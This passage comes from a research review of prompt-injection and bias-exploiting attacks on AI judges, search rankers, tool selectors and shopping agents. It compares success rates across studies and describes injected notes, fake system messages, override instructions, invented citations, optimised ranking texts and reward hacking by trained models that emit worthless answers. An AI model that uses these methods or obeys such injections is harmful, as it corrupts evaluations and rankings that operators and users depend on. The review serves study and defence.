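In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the combination of handwritten tricks won 1.8% of comparisons with Openchat-3.5 as the judge and 12.8% with Mistral-7B. The same kind of attack succeeded far more often when Li and colleagues used it in RobustJudge, their framework for testing judges. They tested the same two models, among others, although their Openchat-3.5 may have been a slightly different release.

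| | JudgeDeceiver paper | RobustJudge, pairwise | RobustJudge, pointwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Open questions from MT-Bench | Machine translation | Machine translation |
| Attacked answer | Absurd or malicious | Deliberately flawed | Deliberately flawed |
| Competing answer | One of 50 good answers | The reference translation | None |
| Success | The judge names the target | The judge doesn't name the reference | The score changes by more than the answer's quality |
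| Combined attack | 1.8% and 12.8% | 51.06% | 94.55% |

The pointwise figure is a poor measure of whether an injection makes an answer win. As explained earlier, Li and colleagues subtract the change in an answer's measured quality from the change in its rescaled score, and count any positive remainder as a success. For translations, they measure quality with BLEURT, a program that rates how close a text's meaning is to the reference. Adding an injection to a translation usually makes it less like the reference. Suppose the judge gives a bad translation 3 out of 10 both with and without the injection, while the measured quality falls from 0.40 to 0.34. The remainder is 0 − (−0.06) = 0.06, so the attack counts as a success even though the judge's score did not change.

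This helps explain why attacks on some judges have high success rates but small average remainders. Seven attacks on GPT-5 had a mean pointwise success rate of 82.82% and a mean remainder of 0.118, little more than one point on the ten-point scale. A few results are much more serious. Injecting an instruction to ignore earlier instructions succeeded against gpt-oss-120B 99.72% of the time, with a mean remainder of 0.86, so the judge must have moved many bad answers from near the bottom of the scale to near the top.

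The pairwise figure is the fairer comparison because it is closer to Shi and colleagues' measure. The judge's prompt template made a large difference to this figure. Li and colleagues tested three published templates and one of their own on translation, using four open judges. The Vanilla template gives the judge a role, a task and an output format. Google Vertex adds criteria and asks for an explanation. Arena-Hard does the same and also asks the judge to write its own answer first. The table shows the pairwise success rate of the combined attack.

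| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Li and colleagues' template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openchat-3.5 | 10% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 6.3% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 87.1% | 50.4% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 2.5% | 55% | 0% |

For Openchat-3.5, the rates with the three published templates run from 0.4% to 10%. Shi and colleagues' 1.8% falls within that range, so the results no longer disagree. The rates for Mistral-7B are far above 12.8% with every template, so the difference for this judge remains unexplained.

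The sandwich template probably isn't the main cause, because adding a closing instruction did not reduce success in Li and colleagues' tests. Mistral-7B may find it harder to tell a flawed translation from a good one than to reject an answer about Dracula, but that can't explain the 87.1% success rate with Arena-Hard. Fake reasoning succeeded in only 1.7% of trials with the same judge and template, so Mistral-7B could usually recognise the better translation when nothing told it to ignore its instructions.

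Some of those successes may be missing verdicts rather than wins. If the injection made Mistral-7B stop before giving a usable verdict, the formula would count a success because the judge had not named the reference. Arena-Hard requires several steps before the verdict, which gives the injection more chances to interrupt the judge. The wording of the injections also differed, since RobustJudge uses a separate version for each task and judging format.

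None of the three published templates protected every judge. Arena-Hard protected Mistral-7B the least but Llama-3.1-8B the most. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fake completion attack succeeded in 73.3% of trials with the Google Vertex template and in none with Arena-Hard.

Li and colleagues built their own template by replacing one component of Arena-Hard at a time and keeping the changes that lowered the success of fake completion on Openchat-3.5. They used only Chinese-to-English translation to build it, then tested it on other language pairs, attacks and judges. The new template reduced the average success of three attacks on Mistral-7B from 61.7% with Arena-Hard to 17.5%, but raised it from 2.1% to 6.1% on Openchat-3.5, the judge used to build the template. A template that protects one judge can therefore make another slightly more vulnerable, so an operator has to test the specific pair of judge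 and template.

### How the task and the number of candidates matter

The task also affects how easily an injection succeeds. Li and colleagues' success rates in pairwise comparisons, averaged over three handwritten attacks and four judges, were between 61.7% and 74% for writing code and summarising code or text, 35.3% for translation, and about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual questions. Maloyan and Namiot's search also succeeded more often on a human-preference dataset (68.7% of cases) than on code review (51.8%).

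This is probably because a judge can check a mathematical answer against its own working, whereas the quality of a summary depends partly on taste. But this advantage varies greatly between judges. On mathematics, the average rate was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60% for Mistral-7B. A clear right answer doesn't help a judge that can't work it out or that abandons the task when told to.

Li and colleagues also increased the number of candidates from two to ten, using Openchat-3.5 on summaries of text and code. The attacked answer came first less often as the set grew, with the largest drop between two and three candidates. Under the simple model above, greedy decoding would produce no such drop if the injection's shift were fixed and larger than every rival's lead. Handwritten injections seem to produce a smaller or less stable shift, so each added candidate raises the chance of a rival they can't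 beat.

Fake reasoning did better than the combined attack in these larger sets, although the combined attack had been stronger on translation. A fixed injection that works best in one kind of comparison may therefore be the wrong choice for another, and an attacker can't know this without testing it.

### Fixed injections against the judges of 2026

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested current frontier judges on 300 pairs of answers, half from LLMBar and half from JudgeBench, a dataset of difficult questions with correct answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, first without an injection and then with one of three injections added to the wrong answer.

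The first text was a note to the evaluator claiming that the answer had been checked against the official solution and should win. The second imitated a system message ordering the judge to choose the answer. The third gave no instruction and only claimed, in the author's voice, that the answer was fully correct. The success rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that the text reversed.

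| Judge | Note to the evaluator | Fake system message | Claim to be correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3% | 42.8% | not reported |

The note reversed at most 2.3% of correct verdicts on the four frontier judges. Each rate is based on only one to about six changed verdicts, so the differences among the four mean little. The gap between them and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, is far too large to be due to chance.

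These results are compatible with the 82.82% that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-5. Li and colleagues counted small changes relative to an answer's quality when the judge scored it alone, whereas Subramanian counted how often the judge reversed its choice between two answers. The GPT-5.6 results better show whether a bad answer with a simple injection can beat a good one.

For Haiku 5.5, the attack usually backfired. Its accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the wrong answers carried the note. The note reversed a few correct verdicts but led Haiku to correct about 60% of its original mistakes. Subramanian suggests that the judge treated the note as evidence against the answer that carried it, which would correspond to a negative shift D in the model above.

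The 2.3% success rate doesn't reflect the rise in accuracy because it leaves out verdicts that the note changed in the right direction. The rise also depends on the test's design, because only wrong answers carried the note. If good answers carried it too, a judge that penalised the note might reject some of them.

The plain claim to be correct reversed 5% of Haiku's correct verdicts, more than either of the two texts that contained an order. It may have worked better because it resembles something an honest author would write.

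Subramanian also tested 14 typed decision models, which return probabilities and write no text. The note reversed 0% to 4.7% of correct verdicts for five models and 16.7% to 49% for the other nine. A model's accuracy did not reliably predict its resistance to the note. The note reversed 0% of correct verdicts for DReX-Max and 0.4% for d1-ultra, the two most accurate decision models overall, but 49% for Mercury-Decide, the third most accurate.

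Model size did not reliably predict the rate either. In the Kev family, the rate rose from 23% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 32% for the 4-billion model and 36% for the 9-billion model. The smallest model was near chance at judging to begin with, so its lower rate does not mean it is a better judge.

A model can also resist one injected text but be more vulnerable than another model to a different one. The note had no effect on DReX-Max, but the fake system message reversed 5.1% of its correct verdicts, compared with 1.2% of Mercury-Decide's. An operator who tested either model with a single injection could draw the wrong conclusion.

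All the judges had instructions to treat the answers as data and ignore any instructions or claims about grading inside them. Subramanian did not repeat the test without this warning, so it is unclear how much of the frontier judges' resistance comes from the warning and how much from their training. The warning alone was not enough, since Qwen3.5-4B received it and still changed more than three quarters of its correct verdicts.

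The more important limit is that Subramanian wrote the three texts in advance and did not revise them for any judge, while a real attacker could try many versions. In the null-model experiments, GPT-4 rejected readable pleas more than 99% of the time but chose a text that forged its template in most comparisons. Current frontier models may well resist that forgery too, but the low success rates of three plain notes don't show that they would. Typed decision models may be especially vulnerable to a random search, because they return the probabilities that the search needs and cost very little to query.

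## Experiments on search results, tools and preference labels

Lists of web pages, product listings or tool descriptions are often longer than the lists of responses in chatbot comparisons, and the individual texts are often shorter. A search system usually has to retrieve a candidate before the judge reads it, so an injection can fail because the text containing it is never retrieved.

### JudgeDeceiver on three practical tasks

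Shi and colleagues tested JudgeDeceiver, their gradient-based attack, in three small case studies. For each of five web search queries, they tuned a sequence for one contradictory Google result. For preference labels, they took five pairs of answers from a dataset used to train chatbots and used the answer labelled as rejected in each pair for the attack. For tool selection, they tried to make the model choose an irrelevant tool over the right one.

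| Candidates | Items attacked | Tests per item | ASR (target chosen) | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 5 search results | 5 | 20 sets of each size | 80% to 100% | 0% to 20% |
| 2 answers to label | 5 | 10 rival answers | 95% to 100% | 0% |
| 3 to 5 tool descriptions | 5 | 20 sets of each size | 80% to 100% | 0% |

These rates are as high as those on chatbot answers, but they come from only 15 targets. In the search and tool tests, a single loss moves an item's rate by five points. All five tools competed for the same user request. Each set contained one suitable tool and others chosen at random, so going from three tools to five added almost no serious competition. The search sequences also had an easier test, because Shi and colleagues tuned them on sets of five shadow results and never tested them on longer lists.

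The preference study didn't train a model on the labels, so it doesn't show how many reversed labels it would take to change a model's behaviour.

### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Handwritten injections had little effect on the small judges in Shi and colleagues' main experiments, but they worked far better against models that rank search passages. Qian and colleagues call the two injections described above "decision objective hijacking", which replaces the task, and "decision criteria hijacking", which redefines relevance. They used web passages that people had graded for relevance. The ranker first judged each set of passages without an injection, and the researchers then added an injection to a passage it had not chosen. They counted the attack as successful if the ranker then chose that passage or put it first in a list of four.

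*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same models and the original code, again using up to 4,096 cases per condition. Each cell below gives the original success rate followed by the replication's, both for injections at the end of the passage.

| Ranker | Task replaced, pairwise | Relevance redefined, pairwise | Task replaced, listwise | Relevance redefined, listwise |
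| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% / 100% | 3% / 3% | 16% / 30% | 29% / 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% / 96% | 27% / 8% | 20% / 22% | 29% / 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% / 96% | 95% / 95% | 52% / 55% | 98% / 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% / 99% | 71% / 71% | 95% / 93% | 98% / 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 55% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 59% / 40% | 100% / 100% |

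Replacing the task worked on every ranker in pairwise comparisons. Redefining relevance usually did better in listwise ranking, where it almost always succeeded on the larger models. In a third format, setwise ranking, the model picks only the best of four passages. In Yin and colleagues' tests, both strategies succeeded in at least 70% of setwise cases on every model in the table.

In the replication, the researchers also found an error in the original task-replacing text for listwise ranking. The error led to invalid outputs, and they corrected it after contacting Qian and colleagues. The corrected text still did worse than redefining relevance, so the original conclusion stands. The reported success rates exclude invalid rankings. Llama-3.3-70B gave a valid ranking in only 2,919 of 4,096 cases, and counting the others as failures would lower its success rate from 55% to 39%.

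Most of the other results agreed closely, but those for Qwen3-8B did not. Redefining relevance reversed 27% of its pairwise preferences in the original study and 8% in the replication. In setwise ranking, the rate was 62% in the original and 84% in the replication. Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences in the computing environment caused the discrepancies. Evidently, two laboratories can run the same attack on a small model and get success rates about 20 points apart.

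### Larger models, longer texts and other designs

The replication broadly supports Qian and colleagues' conclusion about more capable models, but the trend is uneven. When the injection redefined relevance in pairwise ranking, its success rate against Gemma-3 models was 4% at 1 billion parameters, 38% at 4 billion, 92% at 12 billion and 71% at 27 billion. Against Qwen3 models, it was 75% at 0.6 billion, 3% at 1.7 billion, 8% at 8 billion, 98% at 14 billion and 95% at 32 billion.

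Some small models may resist attacks only because they can't follow instructions well, whether the operator's or the attacker's. The smallest Gemma model, for example, ranked passages much worse than a keyword search did and had trouble producing valid output.

Qian and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in a test on real web pages. They took ten trending queries, retrieved ten Google results for each, and added an injection to the end of the page that the model ranked last. Across 11 wordings of the ranking prompt, the page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, but by only 0.75 to 2.25 places with Llama-3-70B. This is weak evidence that larger models are safer, because the test used only ten queries and the results varied widely. The test does show that an attack that nearly always succeeds with short passages may leave a full web page well below first place.

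Text length may explain part of that difference, since an injection makes up a smaller share of a long page. In the replication, attacks succeeded most often on encyclopedia entries, which averaged 50 words, and more often on biomedical texts (161 words) than on arguments (292 words). But scientific abstracts (214 words) were harder to attack than the arguments despite being shorter, so length cannot be the only cause. Product entries and tool descriptions are often short, which would favour the attacker.

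The two studies differ on where in a passage the injection works best. Qian and colleagues concluded that placement hardly matters, although in their test, moving the injection to the front cut its pairwise success on Qwen3-32B from 95% to 59%. The replication got a similar 58%, and also found that injections at the end did more damage to setwise rankings for 14 of 15 models.

Two Flan-T5 models were the most resistant rankers in the replication. They have an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the model reads the whole prompt in both directions before another part writes the answer, whereas most current language models process text only from left to right. No attack succeeded against them in more than 7.3% of pairwise or setwise cases. The three-billion-parameter version ranked clean passages as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, so poor ranking ability does not explain its resistance.

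Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes the model less likely to follow the last instruction. The experiment tested only one family of such models, so it can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training. Flan-T5 failed to produce usable listwise rankings even without an attack.

### Options that contain only an order

*OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests injections on their own, whereas an injection normally accompanies an answer, even if a bad one. It adds a fifth option to 3,000 multiple-choice questions, containing nothing about the question, only text urging the model to choose it. The 16 versions of this text appeal to authority, promise a reward, make a threat, or use a plain command or a trick such as fake reasoning. Unlike the author of a candidate response, this attacker knows which letter the option will have.

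The benchmark's main success rate counts every correct answer that becomes wrong, even if the model switches to another ordinary option. The share of questions on which the model chose the injected option more closely measures whether the attacker achieved their goal.

| Model | Authority | Reward | Threat | Command or trick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
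| Grok 4.1 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 2% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 5% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 8% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6% | 12% | 18% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 16% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 27% | 39% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14% | 27% | 40% | 21% |

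Some individual results were far more extreme than these averages. One threat combined an instruction to disregard the question with a warning that any other choice would earn a score of zero on the exam. It reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 88% to 1.5% and GPT-5's from 89% to 62%. Under a threat about a computer virus, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 89%. The scoring threat may have worked so much better because a scoring rule could plausibly appear in an exam, unlike a virus warning.

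Each of the 16 injections made Claude Haiku 4.5 more accurate. In Subramanian's test of fixed notes, Haiku 5.5 also improved, apparently by treating the note as evidence against the wrong answer it was attached to. That can't explain Haiku 4.5's gain, because the injected option wasn't one of the original wrong answers. Liou and colleagues suggest that an odd option may prompt some models to reason more carefully.

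They then ran the test on two practical tasks with four of the models. In tool selection, the injected option was added to a list of ten similar tools, and the models chose it in 1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 13% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of cases, averaged over the four kinds of injection. When judging two chatbot answers, the models chose the injected option in 1% to 7% of cases. These rates are far below JudgeDeceiver's, but the injections were not tuned to any model and came with no tool or answer to promote.

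The judging results also show that the benchmark's broader success rate can be misleading. Threats turned almost 10% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but the model chose the injected option in only 1% of all cases. Most of the changed verdicts must have gone to the other real answer, which would not help an attacker who wanted the injected option to win.

Position mattered here too. When Liou and colleagues moved the injected option into one of the first four places, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 16% to 41% for Qwen3-8B and from 19% to 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest that models are more familiar with four-option questions and so are less likely to choose a fifth option.

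### Several injected candidates

If injections bring in sales or visitors, several authors may use them at once. In the experiments closest to this, Qian et al. and Yin et al. put injections in every irrelevant passage among the top 100 search results and left the relevant ones clean. They measured the damage with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the most relevant passages fill the top ten places.

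In the original study, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.11 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.74 to 0.07 for Llama-3-70B. In the replication, the average score across rankers and attacks fell from 0.66 to 0.29. A plain keyword search scored 0.51, so under attack the operator would have gotten better results without the language model.

These results fit the simple model of judging above, which predicts that honest candidates do badly when several rivals inject. The irrelevant passages all carried the same kind of claim about the same marker, so their claims often competed within one prompt, but the clean passages still did badly. However, nDCG doesn't record which of the injected passages won, so these experiments can't show whether the better injection or the better page wins when two attackers compete.

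Yin and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic because one attacker would have to know which pages are irrelevant and control all of them. Many independent writers could produce something similar by each editing their own page. But writers with relevant pages would have the same reason to inject, so the rankings might suffer less.

### Sellers competing for a recommendation

*SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a typical case in which a seller on a shopping site controls one of about ten listings and succeeds by getting it into the top few. Shoppers also read the listing, so the seller wants the added text to sound natural.

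Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, designed an optimised attack for this purpose, called Rank Anything First (RAF). JudgeDeceiver starts with a full sequence and swaps tokens in it, whereas RAF writes its text from left to right. For each new token, it uses gradients to shortlist 512 possibilities. It then calculates how much each one would help the product's rank and how naturally it would continue the text. The weight on naturalness is

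w_read = β × (H_max − H) ÷ H_max

where H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, H_max is the highest possible uncertainty, and β is a constant. If the model strongly expects a particular word, RAF mostly respects that expectation. If many words would fit, it has more freedom to choose one that raises the rank. It draws the final choice partly at random, to avoid getting stuck.

In randomly ordered lists of ten books, cameras or coffee machines, a product's average rank should be about 5.5 without an attack. RAF's 30-token texts improved the average across the three categories to between 3.2 and 3.9 on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. An older gradient-based method left products at 5.6 or worse in every test, so it may have had no effect or even worsened their rank.

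Optimizing for natural text as well as rank seems to have improved RAF's results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank was 3.7 with both goals and 5.0 with rank alone. With JudgeDeceiver, by contrast, dropping the perplexity loss made almost no difference. Some of RAF's texts read like ordinary advertising, and one claimed that a book had won the Pulitzer Prize. RAF also tended to produce nearly the same phrases for different coffee machines, which a site could detect by comparing listings.

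The attack did not transfer to a much larger model. Xing and colleagues tuned texts for cameras on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average rank was 3.4. When they showed the same texts to GPT-5.1, the average rank was 5.8, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected with no attack, though they describe this as partial effectiveness.

Shopping agents can also talk to sellers before choosing. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which agents acting for customers search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the sellers' agents, and pay for an offer. Some sellers' descriptions contained fake awards, fake reviews or warnings about competitors. Others contained a basic injection that imitated a system instruction to choose the seller, or a stronger one that imitated an emergency alert. The alert said that the authorities had closed or were investigating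 competing businesses, and it could name them. A restaurant owner usually knows which nearby restaurants to name, whereas someone submitting a response to a judge ordinarily can't see the rival responses.

These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and the small Qwen3-4B, injections often redirected all payments to the manipulative sellers. Fake credentials and reviews also increased payments to those sellers with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B.

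A seller might gain more by answering quickly. Across the models, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. This is a form of position bias that a seller can exploit by replying faster, whereas the author of a candidate response usually can't control its place in the prompt.

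Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse even without manipulation. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so a seller in a long list has to attract the agent's attention before it can make an offer.

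### Getting past the search stage

Most of these experiments gave the model the attacked text directly. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also included the earlier steps of a product search. A retriever found ten products, Qwen3-8B reranked them, and the same model then read the top five and recommended three. The attacked product had ranked tenth before the attack, so it had to climb at least five places to be considered for recommendation.

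An injection changes the text that the retriever searches, so the attack itself can make a product drop out of the results. The table averages over a keyword retriever and one that compares meanings. An attack counts as successful if the model recommended the product.

| Attack | Product still retrieved | Success if retrieval is guaranteed | Success in the full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redefined relevance | 59.3% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
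| TAP (text revised along several branches) | 88.3% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| CORE, written as a review | 92.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE, written as reasoning | 94.8% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The success rate fell most for the attack that redefines relevance. Its fixed instructions are unrelated to the shopper's query, so they dilute the words that made the product a match. Failed retrieval explains only part of the drop, since removing 41% of the products would alone have cut the success rate from 43.5% to about 26%. The reranker must account for the rest. It favoured attacked products near the end of its list. The attacked product was there when retrieval was guaranteed, but the order could change in the full system.

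RAF failed even with guaranteed retrieval, so the search stage wasn't its main problem. Yin and colleagues point out that they tuned RAF for the recommending model's prompt, while the reranker used a different prompt. The product also had to move from tenth place into the final three, whereas Xing and colleagues had counted any improvement in average rank.

The CORE attacks use a second language model to write persuasive text and revise it up to five times based on the system's replies. The version written as reasoning repeated the shopper's query, so the retriever often ranked the product higher, and the attack did better in the full system than when retrieval was guaranteed. These rates may overstate the danger to a real shop, because the researchers chose Qwen3-8B partly because it was vulnerable, and the system received only product titles and descriptions. Real shops can also use ratings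 and past sales, which are harder for a seller to fake.

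## Answers that win without giving the judge an instruction

In the product-search tests, the attack that did best in the full system contained no instructions to the model. Other studies have also found that an answer can win undeservedly without containing instructions to the judge. A judge that ignored every instruction in the candidates could still choose such an answer.

### Learning which edits a judge rewards

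*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called BITE that learns by trial and error which edits raise a judge's score. The attacker starts with an ordinary answer and has eight possible edits: a cheerful tone, an emoji, padding, an irrelevant fact, Markdown formatting, a JSON layout, an invented book citation, and a claim that many people endorse the answer. In each round, a small language model makes one edit to one of the three best versions so far, and the judge scores the result. The attack stops after 25 rounds.

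Choosing the next edit is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to divide the available plays between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. BITE represents the question and the current answer as a vector x and picks the edit b with the highest value of

xᵀθ_b + α × √(xᵀ A_b⁻¹ x)

The first term is the predicted score gain for this edit, based on earlier rounds. The second term is larger when BITE has rarely tried the edit on similar answers, and α sets its weight. After each round, BITE updates θ_b and A_b with the actual change in score.

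The table compares the average gain in score from the best of five fixed attacks, mostly handwritten injections, with the gain from the best of three automatic jailbreak methods.

| Judge | Best fixed attack | Best jailbreak method | BITE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.29 | 1.28 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.21 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.08 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.73 |
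| o3-mini | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.36 |

BITE did best on every judge, but the comparison with injections is unfair because each injection was tried once, while BITE kept the best of 25 tries. If a judge's scores vary from run to run, the highest of 25 scores will usually beat the first even if no edit has any effect. The jailbreak methods had as many tries as BITE, and they did nearly as well on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

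Learning which edits to choose also contributed less than the edits themselves. On factual questions from AlpacaEval, BITE turned the pairwise verdict in the attacker's favour in 69.5% of cases, compared with 64.7% for choosing edits at random and 49.5% for repeatedly rewriting the answer for clarity. Some of the verdicts won by rewriting for clarity may be deserved, since a clearer answer can be a better one.

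Across all AlpacaEval questions, the average pairwise result rose from −0.83 to 0.27, where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win. If there were no ties, the answers went from winning about 9% of comparisons to winning about 63%.

All the judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers and to italics, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B rewarded special characters while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. Answers tuned for one judge often failed on another, so an attacker needs scores from the judge that will make the decision. An attacker can get these from a leaderboard that accepts repeated submissions, but not from a one-off hiring decision.

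Yang and colleagues also tested JudgeDeceiver on a reasoning judge, an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The white-box experiments described earlier had not included one. After 600 steps, JudgeDeceiver had not raised the score, whereas BITE raised it by 2.0 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to JudgeDeceiver optimising the first tokens of the reply, where a reasoning model writes its reasoning and not its verdict. They did not try the workaround suggested earlier of optimising for a favourable start to the reasoning. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, JudgeDeceiver gained 1.0 and 2.0 points, against 1.5 and 1.9 for BITE.

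### Where prompt injection ends

Yang and colleagues describe BITE's edits as preserving the answer's meaning. They had GPT-5 rate how similar the edited answers were to the originals, on a scale from −1 to 1. Padding and JSON scored 1, but the invented citation, which adds a false claim, scored 0.72.

An invented citation is false evidence about the question and could also mislead a human reader. It is fraud, but calling it prompt injection would stretch the term to cover any lie in an answer. In the example that Yang and colleagues gave the editing model, the claim of popularity is an added note that most previous evaluators gave the answer full marks. The note contains no command, but it is best to count it as an injection because it is meant for the judge and concerns the judge's task.

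BITE's overall results combine all eight edits, so they do not show how much of the gain came from harmless formatting rather than invented evidence. In one test, an OpenAI detector flagged every ordinary injection but none of BITE's answers. A filter that looks for instructions can't be expected to catch a false reference or a cheerful tone.

### Fake citations and angry answers

Subramanian tested some of these edits separately on current judges, using pairs of answers in which one was already labelled as better. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed after each edit.

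| Judge | Worse answer cites a fake book | Worse answer cites a fake web page | Worse answer made longer | Worse answer made cheerful | Better answer made angry | Better answer made sad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31% | 28% | 6% | 9% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 33% | 32% | 3% | 2% | 91% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 29% | 30% | 3% | 2% | 86% | 69% |
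| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 31% | 27% | 3% | 2% | 91% | 58% |

Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for each of these judges, and reasoning made little difference. Only a minority of these changes could have been corrections. Opus 5.5 chose the better answer in 89% of unedited pairs, so about 11% of its verdicts were wrong before the citations were added. If its accuracy was similar on the pairs used for this test, at least 20% of all its verdicts must have switched from the better answer to the one with the fake book.

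A note telling the evaluator to prefer the wrong answer reversed only 0.4% of Opus 5.5's correct verdicts. A false reference seems far more dangerous to this judge than a plain injection, although the tests used different pairs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the false reference's effect, because making the worse answer longer changed only 3% of verdicts. This comparison is also inexact, since each kind of edit had its own set of 150 pairs.

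Tone has larger effects but is less useful to an attacker. An angry rewrite of the better answer changed 91% of Opus 5.5's verdicts, but an attacker can't rewrite a rival's answer, and making the attacker's own answer cheerful had little effect. The risk is that an honest author who writes angrily or sadly loses to a worse answer.

The prompt told the judges to put correctness first, then following instructions, then helpfulness, which weakens the argument that a judge should prefer a calm answer to an angry one. Subramanian also had two models check whether the rewrites kept the original substance, and 83% to 100% passed for each kind of edit in the table. A further test with fake quotations is unreliable because only 6% of those rewrites passed.

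### Answers with almost nothing in them

Some judges accept answers that make no claim. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference. The researchers submitted single punctuation marks and what they call reasoning openers, short phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, judges accepted such answers as much as 80% to 90% of the time, in tests that included GPT-4o and Claude 4.

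A punctuation mark contains no argument or instruction, so these wins are the judge's mistakes. The openers may work because they lead the judge to supply the missing solution and then grade its own work, but that wouldn't explain why punctuation also works.

Newer judges vary widely in which worthless answers they accept. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) submitted 14 kinds of worthless answer to judges on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a model from 2026, accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 84.7% of the problems but a reasoning opener on only 3.2%. The newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted the opener on 1.5% and never accepted the brace. Both models had been told to reject nonsensical answers. A judge can therefore reject nearly every kind of worthless answer and still accept one kind often.

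These judges saw one candidate at a time, along with a reference. If software picks among the answers such a judge accepts, a brace can tie with a correct solution. The tests do not show that it would beat a good answer in a pairwise prompt, where the judge sees both.

### Which errors a model finds in training

A model trained against a judge can find worthless answers that win without anyone devising them. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to each question, the judge decides which are correct, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud and colleagues describe a training run in which the model learned on its own to write almost nothing but reasoning openers.

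Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which of a judge's errors a model would exploit first. Their prediction combines two rates measured before training: the propensity p, which is how often the model produces a pattern, and the false-positive rate FPR, which is how often the judge accepts that pattern as correct. With N answers per training step,

exposure = N × p × FPR

This is the number of answers with that pattern that the judge should reward in one step at the start of training. The experiments used 32 questions with eight answers each, so N was 256. The table shows the calculation for two of the runs.

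| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace | 2.46% | 69% | 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning opener | 0.66% | 86% | 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 ≈ 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim to be correct, with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 256 × 0.0140 × 0.90 ≈ 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 256 × 0.0187 × 0.30 ≈ 1.4 |

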